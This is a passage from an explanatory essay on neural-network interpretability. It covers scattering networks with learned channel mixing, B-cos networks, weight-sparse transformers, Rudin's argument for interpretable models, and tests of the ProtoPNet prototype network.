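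Each correction uses D twice, once to reconstruct β and once to adjust α. When the researchers let training choose a separate matrix for the adjustment (last row of the table), accuracy rose by 2.7 points, but the layers no longer minimised the formula. "Sparse coding" was therefore no longer a true description of them, even though their wiring was unchanged. The researchers kept the restricted version because they could analyse it.

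### Reaching the accuracy of an ordinary network

In *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) moved the learning inside the scattering network but kept the wavelets fixed. After each set of wavelets, they inserted a learned matrix that mixes the channels at each position separately (a 1×1 convolution). They then added a second learned step, which expands the channels, sets small values to zero and recombines the rest.

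Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, removed the thresholds and kept only the channel matrices:

xⱼ₊₁ = |W Pⱼ xⱼ|

Here xⱼ is the input to a layer, Pⱼ is the learned matrix, W applies the wavelets and the bars denote the modulus. A further version adds a skip connection, which passes on the wavelet output both with and without the modulus. The table compares all these networks by top-1 error, the share of images whose top-ranked label is wrong.

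| Network | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Scattering with a linear classifier | 73.0% |
| With learned channel matrices (2020) | 42.3% |
| With learned matrices and thresholds (2020) | 29.7% to 31.4% |
| With learned matrices and modulus only (2021) | 35.9% |
| With learned matrices, modulus and skip connection (2021) | 30.1% |
| ResNet-18, an ordinary network | 30.2% |

Fixed spatial filters can therefore match ResNet-18, which learns all its filters. The main drawback is size, since the 2020 network with thresholds has 31.2 million parameters, compared with 11.7 million for ResNet-18, despite having fewer layers. ResNet-18 was also a modest benchmark. Its top-5 accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 94.1% for ResNet-152, a deeper version.

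Most of the gain comes from the channel matrices. In the 2020 networks, they reduced the error by 30.7 points, and the thresholds reduced it by another 11 to 13. The thresholds look less important in the 2021 results, where a network without them did just as well once it had a skip connection.

Guth and his co-authors tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They replaced the modulus with soft thresholding, which keeps the phase and reduces the strength. The error rose from 11.7% to 36.7%, which is worse than the 27.7% of a scattering network with no learned matrices. With skip connections, the error rose from 7.7% to 22.5%. They conclude that the accuracy of deep networks in general relies mostly on discarding phase.

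This is good evidence about the architecture tested, but weaker evidence about ordinary networks. A ReLU network could approximate the modulus by adding the outputs of four kernels with evenly spaced phases, and the first layers of some trained networks contain similar kernels with shifted phases. But a similar error rate doesn't show that the later layers of ResNet-18 work this way.

The skip connection has a drawback, because it leaves where the network keeps or discards phase to be determined by training instead of by the design. Every layer must discard phase without the connection, but with it the next matrix receives versions with and without phase and can use either. This flexibility produced the last 5.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet.

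### The channel matrices have a purpose but no names

The channel matrices account for most of the gain, so a reader who wants to know how the network recognises a zebra needs to know what they compute. Their general purpose is fairly clear. Guth and colleagues say that each matrix finds combinations of channels that are sparse for some categories and not for others, which helps the classifier separate the categories. This describes what training rewards in every matrix, but not what any particular matrix computes.

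The first matrix should be the easiest to name. In the 2020 network, it receives 99 channels, all with exact names, because each of the three colours passes through 33 filters (eight directions with four phases each, and one blur). If one row gave positive weights to vertical and horizontal stripes and negative weights to diagonal ones, we could reasonably call its output a preference for grids. But the next set of wavelets acts on 64 such mixtures, and the next matrix mixes the results again. The last layer's matrix turns 16,896 channels into 512, using about 8.7 million weights. A researcher can say that one of these weights applies to vertical stripes in channel 17 of the layer before, but not what channel 17 represents. This is the same difficulty as with the unnamed channel in the first section, except that here we know the spatial half of the description.

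Zarka and colleagues end their 2020 paper by calling the mathematical properties of these learned matrices a major issue still to be understood. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, a 2023 paper, suggests that looking for a name for each channel may be the wrong approach. It reports experiments in which the weights of trained scattering networks were replaced with random ones that had the same covariances, meaning that overall they emphasized the same combinations of inputs. Wide networks kept most of their accuracy. If the suggestion is right, a name for a single channel describes one random draw, and the information that matters is in the covariances of the whole layer.

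The fixed part may also explain less than it appears to. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reports that networks that learned only to mix channels did slightly worse on ImageNet than fully trained ones, and that random spatial filters performed comparably to learned ones. If random filters do nearly as well, knowing that a filter is a wavelet reveals little about how the network tells categories apart.

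Researchers have continued to combine fixed and learned parts. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) keeps the wavelets fixed and sets the initial channel weights without labels, but supervised training then changes those weights. *Beyond classification* (2026) tests a network for galaxy images that begins with a fixed two-layer scattering transform. The transform gives 81 describable channels for each colour, and ordinary convolutional layers then learn from them. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) uses an exact scattering transform only as a starting point for training a network on textures. Researchers can then compare the trained weights with a known operation, but training may move the weights away from it.

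### Restricting the form of the calculation instead

Engineers can also leave the operations open and restrict the form they take. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele did this in *B-cos Networks* (2022). An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum w · x, where x is its input and w its weights. A B-cos unit keeps w at length 1 and computes

(w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

Here cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, and B is a number the engineer chooses, such as 2. The unit gives its full output only when the input points in the same direction as its weights. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2, the input (3, 4) gives 5, as in an ordinary unit, but (5, 0) gives 1.8, where an ordinary unit would give 3.

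For the input (5, 0), the unit behaves like a linear one with weights (0.36, 0.48), since 0.36 × 5 = 1.8. Every unit behaves linearly in this way for a given input, so the whole network reduces to a single linear map for any one image. Researchers can display this map as a picture, and the pixels' contributions add up exactly to the score. Training also pushes the weights to line up with patterns in the images, so the pictures tend to resemble the object. Böhle and his co-authors report ImageNet accuracy similar to that of ordinary networks.

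The map accounts exactly for one output, but it can mislead anyone who uses it to predict the effect of a change. Going by the weights (0.36, 0.48), raising the second input from 0 to 1 would add 0.48. The unit's output actually rises from 1.8 to 2.83, an increase of 1.03, because the change also brings the input closer to the direction of w. The map also merges all the layers into one, so it does not show which operation any individual layer performs.

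In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while holding most weights at zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then removed the parts of the model that a given task did not need. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, early units detect a quotation mark and distinguish single from double, and a later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type.

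The circuit could do the task without the rest of the model. Deleting the circuit's connections made the model fail, which rules out a complete spare copy elsewhere, like the one in the redundant XOR network. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar training loss. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training still chooses the operations in these models, and sparsity only makes them easier to find.

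### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model would perform as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its readers usually don't know which ones.

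Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this in *UFO*. They explained an image network's outputs using 16 concepts, such as "bed", and measured the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's. For a network that tells indoor scenes from outdoor ones, this distance was 0.93 when concepts could take any value and 6.79 when they had to be probabilities, which are easier to understand. However, it was only 4.20 with yes-or-no concepts, so the easiest explanation to read was not the least accurate. The measure compares only outputs, not how the network reaches them.

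Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. She cites a short list of rules about age and past offences that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend about as well as COMPAS, a commercial system whose workings are secret. She adds that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Underspecification is then an advantage, because engineers can choose a model they understand.

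The argument is convincing for tables of meaningful facts, where a person can read the whole model. It is harder to apply to photographs because a single pixel means very little. A model has to compute more useful quantities from the pixels, and the scattering networks that matched ResNet-18 needed millions of unnamed weights to do so.

### Testing a network that explains itself with examples

Rudin's example for images is a prototype network. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced one called ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2019) and trained it to identify bird species. Ordinary convolutional layers first turn a photograph into a grid of feature lists. The network then compares each list with a set of learned prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training photograph. The closest match to each prototype gives a similarity score, and the network predicts the species from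 a weighted sum of these scores. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same networks without prototypes.

A user might see that the network assigned a species because this bird's head looks like that bird's head. The scores are faithful in that the network adds them up to reach its answer. But "looks like" refers to a distance between feature lists, and the layers that produce those lists compute functions as hard to name as those in any other convolutional network.

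In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested whether this distance agrees with what people see. They made small changes to a photograph's pixels, chosen so that a prototype showing a bird's head matched the bird's belly instead, though the photograph looked the same to a person. Such deliberate changes are rare in practice, but they also found that ordinary JPEG compression could disturb the similarity scores. Two hospitals that compress their X-rays differently could cause the same problem by accident.

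These results show that a readable last step cannot make up for unnamed layers before it, but they don't refute Rudin's argument for models that people can read in full. For example, a COVID-19 network might match an X-ray to a prototype from an infected patient and display two similar patches of lung, even though the distance it computed between them depended on image sharpness.

In *This Looks Like That, Because...* (2020), Nauta, Jutte and colleagues proposed a test of what a match depends on. They changed one property of an image at a time, such as its colour, texture or contrast, and measured how much its similarity to each prototype fell. If removing the colour hardly changes the score, the user knows not to interpret the match as "red head". DeGrave's team applied the same kind of test to X-ray markers, and it was necessary here even though the prototype network's designers had built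 the explanation in.
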